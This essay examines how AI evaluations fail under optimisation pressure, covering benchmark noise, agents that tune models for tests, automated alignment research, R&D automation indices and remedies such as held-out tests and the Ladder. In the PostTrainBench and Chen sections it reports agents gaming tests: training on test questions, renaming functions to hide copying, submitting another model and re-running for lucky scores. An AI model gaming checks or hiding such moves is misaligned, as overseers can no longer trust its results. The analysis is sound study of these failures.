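Repeating a test only removes errors that vary from run to run. If a candidate exploits a flaw in the scoring program, every repeat gives the same inflated score. After each result, agents also look for more of whatever raised the score, so an exploit that would appear in one of 10,000 random candidates can become common within a few rounds.

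### Agents that edit training code

In one simple set-up, an agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it briefly, and keeps the change if the loss on a validation text falls. Researchers can compare agents with the human record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed validation loss in the shortest time. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark based on this contest, in which the best agents recovered 46% of the human speed-up with hints. Agents have improved a lot since then.

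The model doesn't train on the validation text, but the agent checks the loss on that text after every run, so the text isn't a held-out test. If identical runs differ in loss with a standard deviation of 0.003, the best of 100 changes that do nothing will look about 0.0075 better than a typical run, and the best of 10,000 about 0.012 better. An agent that keeps every apparent gain will fill the program with useless edits. Short runs also favour changes that speed up early learning, whether or not they help in a long run. A developer can detect both problems by keeping a second text away from the agent and retraining the best few versions at a larger size.

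Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task with running time as the target. Each new Claude model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. *Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists the average speed-ups: 2.9-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5-fold for Opus 4.5 in November, 30-fold for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

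The multiple depends on how slow the starting program is. If someone had already made that program four times faster, the same final program would count as a 13-fold improvement instead of a 52-fold one. Anthropic therefore warns against reading the result as a real training speed-up, and puts more weight on comparing models on the same code. It doesn't mention a check hidden from the models, or any attempts by the models to cheat. A hidden check would make the result more convincing.

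### Agents that tune a model for one test

In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours on a single processor to raise a base model's score on one benchmark as far as it can. Rank and colleagues combined four base models, each with up to 4 billion parameters, with seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing correct instructions to other software). Agents could find their own data and run the evaluation as they worked. The rules prohibited training on test questions, changing the evaluation or submitting a different model. A language model reviewed every run, and any run it flagged for cheating got the base model's score.

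Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score in the original study in March 2026, at 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% and the developers' own tuned versions 51.1%. Showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their score to 18.1%, so much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching models the expected answer format.

Agents did better on narrow targets. One of them tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, where Google's own tuned version scored 67%. But Google wanted a model that was good at many things, and PostTrainBench doesn't measure what the agent's version lost elsewhere. Newer agents are also uneven. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), one of the base models averaged 36.5% after GPT-5.6 Sol tuned it, compared with 44.8% for the official tuned version. The agent's version scored higher on function calling (93.5% against 84.0%) but much lower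 on creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%).

When Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation, they found 23 violations by five agents, even though the agents often restated the rule against training on test data. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 questions of the science test, repeated ten times. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems and, in one case, renamed the functions to hide the copying. It also looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training data for those. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's official tuned model.

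Opus 4.6 was also flagged for cheating most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That may be true, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and was never flagged.

Researchers have since begun to optimise for PostTrainBench itself. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise scores on it by organising the agent's search for data or its training routine, and adds a method for generating similar tasks for training agents. Some of the later gains may therefore come from training on similar tasks.

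### Automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues kept more measures away from their agents. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models:

- sycophancy
- deception
- hallucination
- power seeking
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty
- complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks)
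- obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes (prompt injection)

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

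A rise from 60% to 80% on a benchmark closes half of the gap to 100%. The agents' target was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, although the ordinary average would be 60%.

The agents knew which benchmarks their methods would be scored on but never saw the test questions. For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. They had not used Petri's results to select any method, so this was the cleanest test.

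For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods reduced misbehaviour in almost every Petri comparison and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following, but acknowledge that the remaining methods may have harmed unmeasured abilities.

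Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. But it was the best of roughly 150 methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. If both groups had drawn independent ideas from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would still be about 1.6 standard deviations better on average than the best of four. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. The result is good evidence that making many attempts with feedback helps, but weak evidence that the agents had better ideas.

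Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent ran the same method again hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". These agents were deliberately selecting on error, and among the flagged methods, only a re-run of this kind reached the top three for its failure. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a prohibited plan. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for agents that do.

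In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, close to the released model's 72%. Because Petri was the target, it could no longer be an independent test.

All of this work concerns failures that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents working on research tasks that are hard to supervise could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

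### Whether laboratory targets can lead to general superiority

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, extends this concern to AI progress as a whole. Reed accepts that agents may automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly produce a system superior to people in every field. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems become good at most tasks only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
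3. Learning more from each example doesn't solve this, because for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data can't replace it.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy.

As evidence that models need to practise, Reed notes that their abilities are very uneven and that companies build training tasks one at a time, sometimes devoting a week of an engineer's time to a single observed failure. Reed also points out that most text describes a task without recording how someone did it. Program code is an exception because the text is the work itself. For other tasks, training on text is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

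Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't replace real-world feedback. First, researchers can't tell whether a simulated improvement is real unless they can test it against the world. Software maintainers, for example, reject many solutions that pass automated tests. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can look up what customers would pay for a new product before someone offers it to them. An isolated laboratory's scores would therefore rise without matching gains outside.

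An experiment Anthropic reported in April 2026 fits this pattern on a small scale. AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while two human researchers had recovered 23%. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The most direct reply is that skills transfer between fields. Anthropic expects systems that can do AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science, but offers no evidence for this. Chen and colleagues found transfer to other tests of the same failure, but those tests are much more alike than programming and running a company. Their results do suggest that optimising several different measures generalises better than optimising one, and a laboratory with automated researchers could optimise many.

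Better simulations answer part of the objection. The program AlphaZero learned chess without any human games because its designers could state the rules exactly. Accurate simulators can do the same for software and some kinds of engineering, though not for negotiation or politics. Reed's claim that the data doesn't exist also seems too strong for many tasks. Better learning helps unless there are no records at all. If a company has 100 records of real negotiations, a model that learns ten times as much from each can get as much from them as today's models would from 1,000.

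Mathematical results can be checked without deployment, because a program can verify a formal proof. The check shows only whether the proof is correct, not whether the result is interesting. In an early project that Clark describes, mathematicians used a Gemini model on around 700 open problems and obtained 13 solutions, of which they considered one interesting. Clark also acknowledges that mathematics and computer science may be unusually suited to AI.

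Reed's argument is a good reason to distrust claims of general superiority based only on laboratory tests. It is less convincing about how long the remaining progress would take. Leading developers' models already have many users, and faster research would help the developers learn from whatever data those users provide.

### Measuring automation itself

Companies have also begun to measure how much of their research AI does. Anthropic published such figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26%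 of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The share of work that Claude leads is a poor measure of speed. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, all the work together would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The increase in this share may also overstate how much the work has changed, because a task that moves from just below the AL4 boundary to just above it counts in full.

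Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A new model that gave Claude's contribution higher ratings would raise the index even if the research hadn't changed. If Anthropic rewarded teams for raising the index, they could also give Claude less direction so that more tasks qualified as AL4, even if the results were worse.

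Other internal measures are also flawed. Anthropic says its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

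Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company, where METR has already examined a large amount of non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outside readers can see METR's main conclusions but can't check most of the evidence behind them.

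## Choosing a target and checking that it still works

Every target discussed so far can fail under enough pressure, so a developer has to choose one for a particular decision and keep checking it. It can do this in six steps:

1. Name the decision that the measure has to settle.
2. Name the outcome the developer wants.
3. List the candidate measures, with their cost, delay, noise and known ways to game them.
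4. Check whether past changes that improved a measure also improved the outcome.
5. Set aside a held-out test.
6. Fix in advance the result that would make the team drop the target.

A hypothetical team building a model for office work has to decide whether to replace its training mixture, A, with mixture B, which includes technical manuals that cost $1 million to license. The team wants to increase the share of jobs in which customers use the model's work without major corrections, measured three months after release. It decides that the licence is worth buying if that share rises by at least 3 percentage points. The team needs to set this threshold before it sees any results, because evidence that would justify a free change may not justify spending $1 million.

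### Three measures of the same two models

The team can't wait three months, so it trains one model on each mixture and compares them in three ways.

| Measure | A | B | Cost and delay | Standard error of the difference | How it can rise without better work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on a common validation text | 2.31 | 2.29 | Minutes | Very small | Training text that resembles the validation text |
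| 500-question benchmark | 70% | 72% | One night | About 2 points | Training text written like the questions |
| Expert review of 40 tasks | 55% accepted | 60% accepted | Two weeks, 80 hours of experts' time | About 8 points | Longer, more polished answers |

The loss is precise but a poor guide to choosing between datasets. B leads by only two tasks in the expert review, which is the measure closest to the outcome.

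*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a benchmark score *p* on *n* independent questions as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 70% on 500 questions, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points. Both models answered the same questions, so the team can compare them question by question. Suppose they disagree on 106 questions, with B right on 58 and A on 48. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then 2.1 points, compared with about 2.9 if they had answered different questions. This fits a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) that the standard error of such a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score.

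B's lead is therefore about one standard error. Two equally good models would split 106 disagreements at least this unevenly nearly 40% of the time. By Miller's sample-size formula, the team would need more than 4,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference. With 500, it can reliably detect only differences of nearly 6 points or more.

Asking each question several times is easier than writing thousands more. A model's answers vary between attempts, and Wang found that this variation usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. In one comparison on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised a lead from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. If variation between attempts causes four fifths of the variance in the office team's comparison, asking each question ten times would reduce the standard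 error from 2.1 to 1.1 points.

Another source of error is that questions may not be independent. If the benchmark asked five questions about each of 100 documents, and a model that misread a document missed all five, the standard error of one score would be 4.6 points. On one real reading test, Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error.

The other source is luck in training, which the team can measure by training a second model on mixture A with different starting parameters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. According to *evalci* (2026), two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, even without retraining. If the two models trained on A differ by 1.5 points, B's 2-point lead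 is weak evidence that B is better, however precisely the team measures the lead.

### Whether past gains carried over

Even a precise benchmark result doesn't show whether customers will benefit. For that, the team needs past changes whose effects on both the benchmark and the outcome it knows. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, studied this problem with 307 randomised tests of changes to a recommendation system. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between a change's measured effect on the proxy and its true effect on the outcome:

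quality = *ρ*/√(1 + *s*²/*v*²)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, *s* is the standard error of the measured effect, and *v* is the standard deviation of the true effects on the proxy. Suppose the team's records contain these values.

| Measure | *ρ* | *v* (points) | *s* (points) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.3 | Much larger than *s* | Very small | 0.30 |
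| 500-question benchmark | 0.7 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.57 |
| Expert review of 40 tasks | 0.9 | 4 | 7.9 | 0.41 |
| Expert review of 400 tasks | 0.9 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.76 |

The benchmark is a better guide than the small expert review, although the experts judge something closer to the outcome. With 400 tasks, the expert review becomes the best of the four proxies. The best proxy therefore depends on how much data the team can collect, which is one of the main conclusions of Tripuraneni and colleagues.

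The team can also use the records to forecast the outcome from a benchmark lead. If true effects on the outcome have a standard deviation of 4 points and an average of zero, B's 2-point lead predicts a gain of about 1.3 points in the share of work customers use. That is below the threshold of 3, so the team keeps mixture A. The chance that B would have exceeded the threshold is still about 30%. If the team finds that too high, it can run the larger review, which would take 800 hours of experts' time.

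The estimate of *ρ* is the weak point. An estimate of 0.7 from 12 past changes is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.9, and few AI developers will have records of the hundreds of comparable changes needed for a precise estimate.

Online platforms have more experience predicting late results from early ones. At a workshop reported in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed that early gains rarely turn into long-run losses, and that an early measurement of an outcome is often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

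Content quality is one of the exceptions. Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. AI developers often change the quality of answers too, so Netflix's 95% figure may be too optimistic for them.

### A held-out test that few people see

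The team now uses the benchmark to choose further changes to mixture A. It also sets aside 500 office tasks from different sources, which need written answers instead of the benchmark's multiple-choice ones. The model attempts each task ten times, so the standard error of a change in this held-out score is about 1.1 points. The different format makes leaked questions and practice in the benchmark's style less likely to inflate the score.

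Looking at a held-out test too often makes it less useful. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 500 yes-or-no questions and can see the score of every submission. They submit 100 random lists of answers, reverse each list that scored below 50%, and then submit the majority answer to every question. The final list will score about 64% on this test and 50% on new questions.

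*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a rule for machine-learning competitions that prevents most of this. The organiser releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the participant sees their previous best again. With a margin of 5 points and a first score of 50%, only about 1% of random lists would produce a new score, so the participant learns almost nothing from the rest.

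In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 to 10,000 submissions multiplies it by about 32. Blum and Hardt's limit on the Ladder's error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so the same increase multiplies the limit by about 1.6. However, halving this limit takes about eight times as many questions.

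On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder and the ordinary method gave very similar leaderboards, because participants had overfitted little. The Ladder is therefore most useful when someone searches very hard, as automated research agents do. It is less effective when one participant has several accounts, because the amount of test data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts (*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, 2015). A company whose teams or agents share what they learn should apply one Ladder to all of them.

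### When to drop the target

In the office team's case, a colleague outside the team keeps the full record of held-out scores. The team sees only the scores that a Ladder with a 3-point margin releases. Before the first round, they agree that the team will stop using the benchmark as its target if, over any three rounds, the benchmark score rises by at least 6 points while the held-out score rises by less than 2.

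| Round | Benchmark | Held-out test | Held-out score the team sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 60.0 | 60 |
| 1 | 73 | 62.6 | 60 |
| 2 | 76 | 65.0 | 66 |
| 3 | 79 | 66.4 | 66 |
| 4 | 82 | 66.8 | 66 |
| 5 | 85 | 66.0 | 66 |

In the first two rounds, the held-out score rose by 0.83 points for every point gained on the benchmark. In the last three, it rose by 0.11 points. The held-out score normally rises somewhat less than the benchmark, because the team chose its changes by the benchmark. The sign of a Goodhart failure is a sharp fall in the ratio of held-out gain to benchmark gain while the benchmark keeps rising at the same pace.

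The drop from 66.8 to 66.0 in round 5 is within the noise and wouldn't justify any action by itself, which is why the rule covers three rounds. Over rounds 3 to 5, the benchmark rose by 9 points and the held-out score by 1, so the rule applies. A false alarm is unlikely, because if the true held-out gain had been 4 points, the chance of measuring a gain below 2 would have been about 3%.

The divergence could have a harmless cause, such as real progress in a skill that the held-out tasks don't need. To find out, the team asks experts to compare the models from rounds 2 and 5 on 100 new tasks without knowing which is which, and the experts prefer the newer model on 48. The standard error is 5 percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely, and the last 9 benchmark points did little for customers. If the experts had clearly preferred the newer model, the team would have needed to replace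 the held-out test instead.

The team returns to the mixture from round 2 and looks for a new target. It could choose the held-out test, but it would then need to build another held-out test to check the new target.

### Why rewarded work displaces other work

The benchmark can stop tracking the outcome even if nobody cheats, because the team's time is limited. If the team spends a week finding text that resembles the benchmark, it has one less week to read customers' complaints.

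Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how this should affect incentives. One of their examples is a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which tests can measure, and curiosity and creative thinking, which they can't. If measurement of the basic skills is perfect, the best reward per unit of effort on them is

*b*₁ − *d* × *b*₂

where *b*₁ is the value of another unit of effort on the measured task, *b*₂ is the value of a unit on the unmeasured one, and *d* is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and each measured unit displaces half an unmeasured one, the best reward is 0.5. If it displaces a whole unit, the best reward is zero. When the two tasks help each other, *d* is negative and the best reward is greater than 1. If the employer can measure the first task only imprecisely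 and the worker dislikes risk, the best reward is closer to zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for a building contractor whose work is worthless without some unmeasured quality, such as attention to detail. If all the contractor's tasks compete for the same time, the best contract pays a fixed fee, even when the employer could measure and reward other parts of the job. The result assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. That is reasonable for people, but training doesn't favour improvements in anything the reward leaves out unless they also help to earn the reward. Removing the reward therefore doesn't solve the problem in training, though stopping earlier can limit the damage.

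The model is a good argument against paying a data team a large bonus for benchmark points. The size of *d* inside a language model is less clear, because it depends on how much training on one skill improves others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend grouping tasks into jobs by how easy they are to measure. In the office team, some people would work on improving the benchmark score, while others, who get no bonus for the score, would look for failures the benchmark misses.

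### Private and rotating tests

An evaluator can also change incentives by hiding which tasks it will test. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game. The evaluator wants a model that does well on all tasks, weighted by how often people need them, but it knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants a high score and may know tasks the evaluator does not.

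There is a proof that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result if it leaves anything out. The developer's score depends only on the published tasks, so the developer has no reason to work on the others. The proof shows only that any such set will fail in at least one possible situation. Where skills transfer well, training for the published tasks may also cover most of the rest.

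Now suppose the evaluator draws one private task at random. The developer's best strategy is to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

4*B* × *T*

*B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. *T* measures how far the mix of tasks the developer expects in the test differs from the mix people need. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tasks' shares in the two mixes. For example, if customers' work is 50% reports, 30% spreadsheets and 20% emails, and the developer expects the test to draw them at 60%, 30% and 10%, *T* is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4*B*.

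The test's actual content doesn't appear in this formula. Even a narrow private test can encourage broad work for as long as the developer believes that the test is broad. But the developer learns from every round. If it starts with correct beliefs about what people need, knows all *F* possible tasks and has seen *m* of them drawn, the limit on the loss becomes

4*Bm*/(*m* + *F*)

This guarantee soon stops being useful. The loss can never exceed *B*, because no task's score can differ by more than that, so the guarantee adds nothing once its limit reaches *B*. This happens when 4*m* = *m* + *F*, or *m* = *F*/3. With 600 possible tasks and 20 drawn in each round, the limit is 0.13*B* after one round, 0.57*B* after five and *B* after ten. The factor of 4 seems larger than necessary for the proof, and a factor of 2 would extend the guarantee until *m* = *F*, or 30 rounds. The test may also keep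 working after the limit reaches *B*. In a simulation by Truong and colleagues with 400 tasks, the losses stayed far below the limit in later rounds.

Rotating the questions isn't enough if the new ones are always the same kind, because the developer still learns which kinds of task to expect. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task it had neglected, for example by following up users' reports of failures. In practice this is slow. They note that HELM, an established public leaderboard, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year.

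### What secrecy costs

Drawing fewer tasks per round reveals less, but it makes the score noisier. Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the number of tasks that best balances the two. The formula gives about three tasks per round when there are 400 possible tasks, the evaluator corrects 10% of its task distribution each round, and each task is a single pass-or-fail question on which models score about 70%. A score from three such questions has a standard error of 26 points, which is too large to choose between two models. The result is more practical if each task is a whole set of questions, because averaging within the set removes much of the noise. But the formula gives noise and lost breadth equal weight, and a buyer comparing two similar models would probably care more about noise.

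Private tests are also harder to trust. Outsiders found many of the faults in public coding benchmarks by reading the tasks. With a private test, they have to take the evaluator's word that the questions are sound and that every developer was treated the same. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can be harder to audit and less accountable to the public.

Secrecy also makes scores hard to contest, because a developer can't show that a question was wrong or irrelevant without seeing it. The evaluator can publish tasks after retiring them and let an independent reviewer inspect the ones still in use, but developers learn more about what to expect from each published round. The test may not be fully private anyway, since an evaluator that runs a commercial model on the developer's servers sends its questions there.

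These drawbacks are smaller inside a company. The office team can ask the colleague who keeps the held-out test to show a disputed task to someone who doesn't work on the model, so for this team the main drawback of secrecy is lower precision. A public ranking that affects sales or regulation needs a formal way to appeal, even though each appeal may reveal another task.
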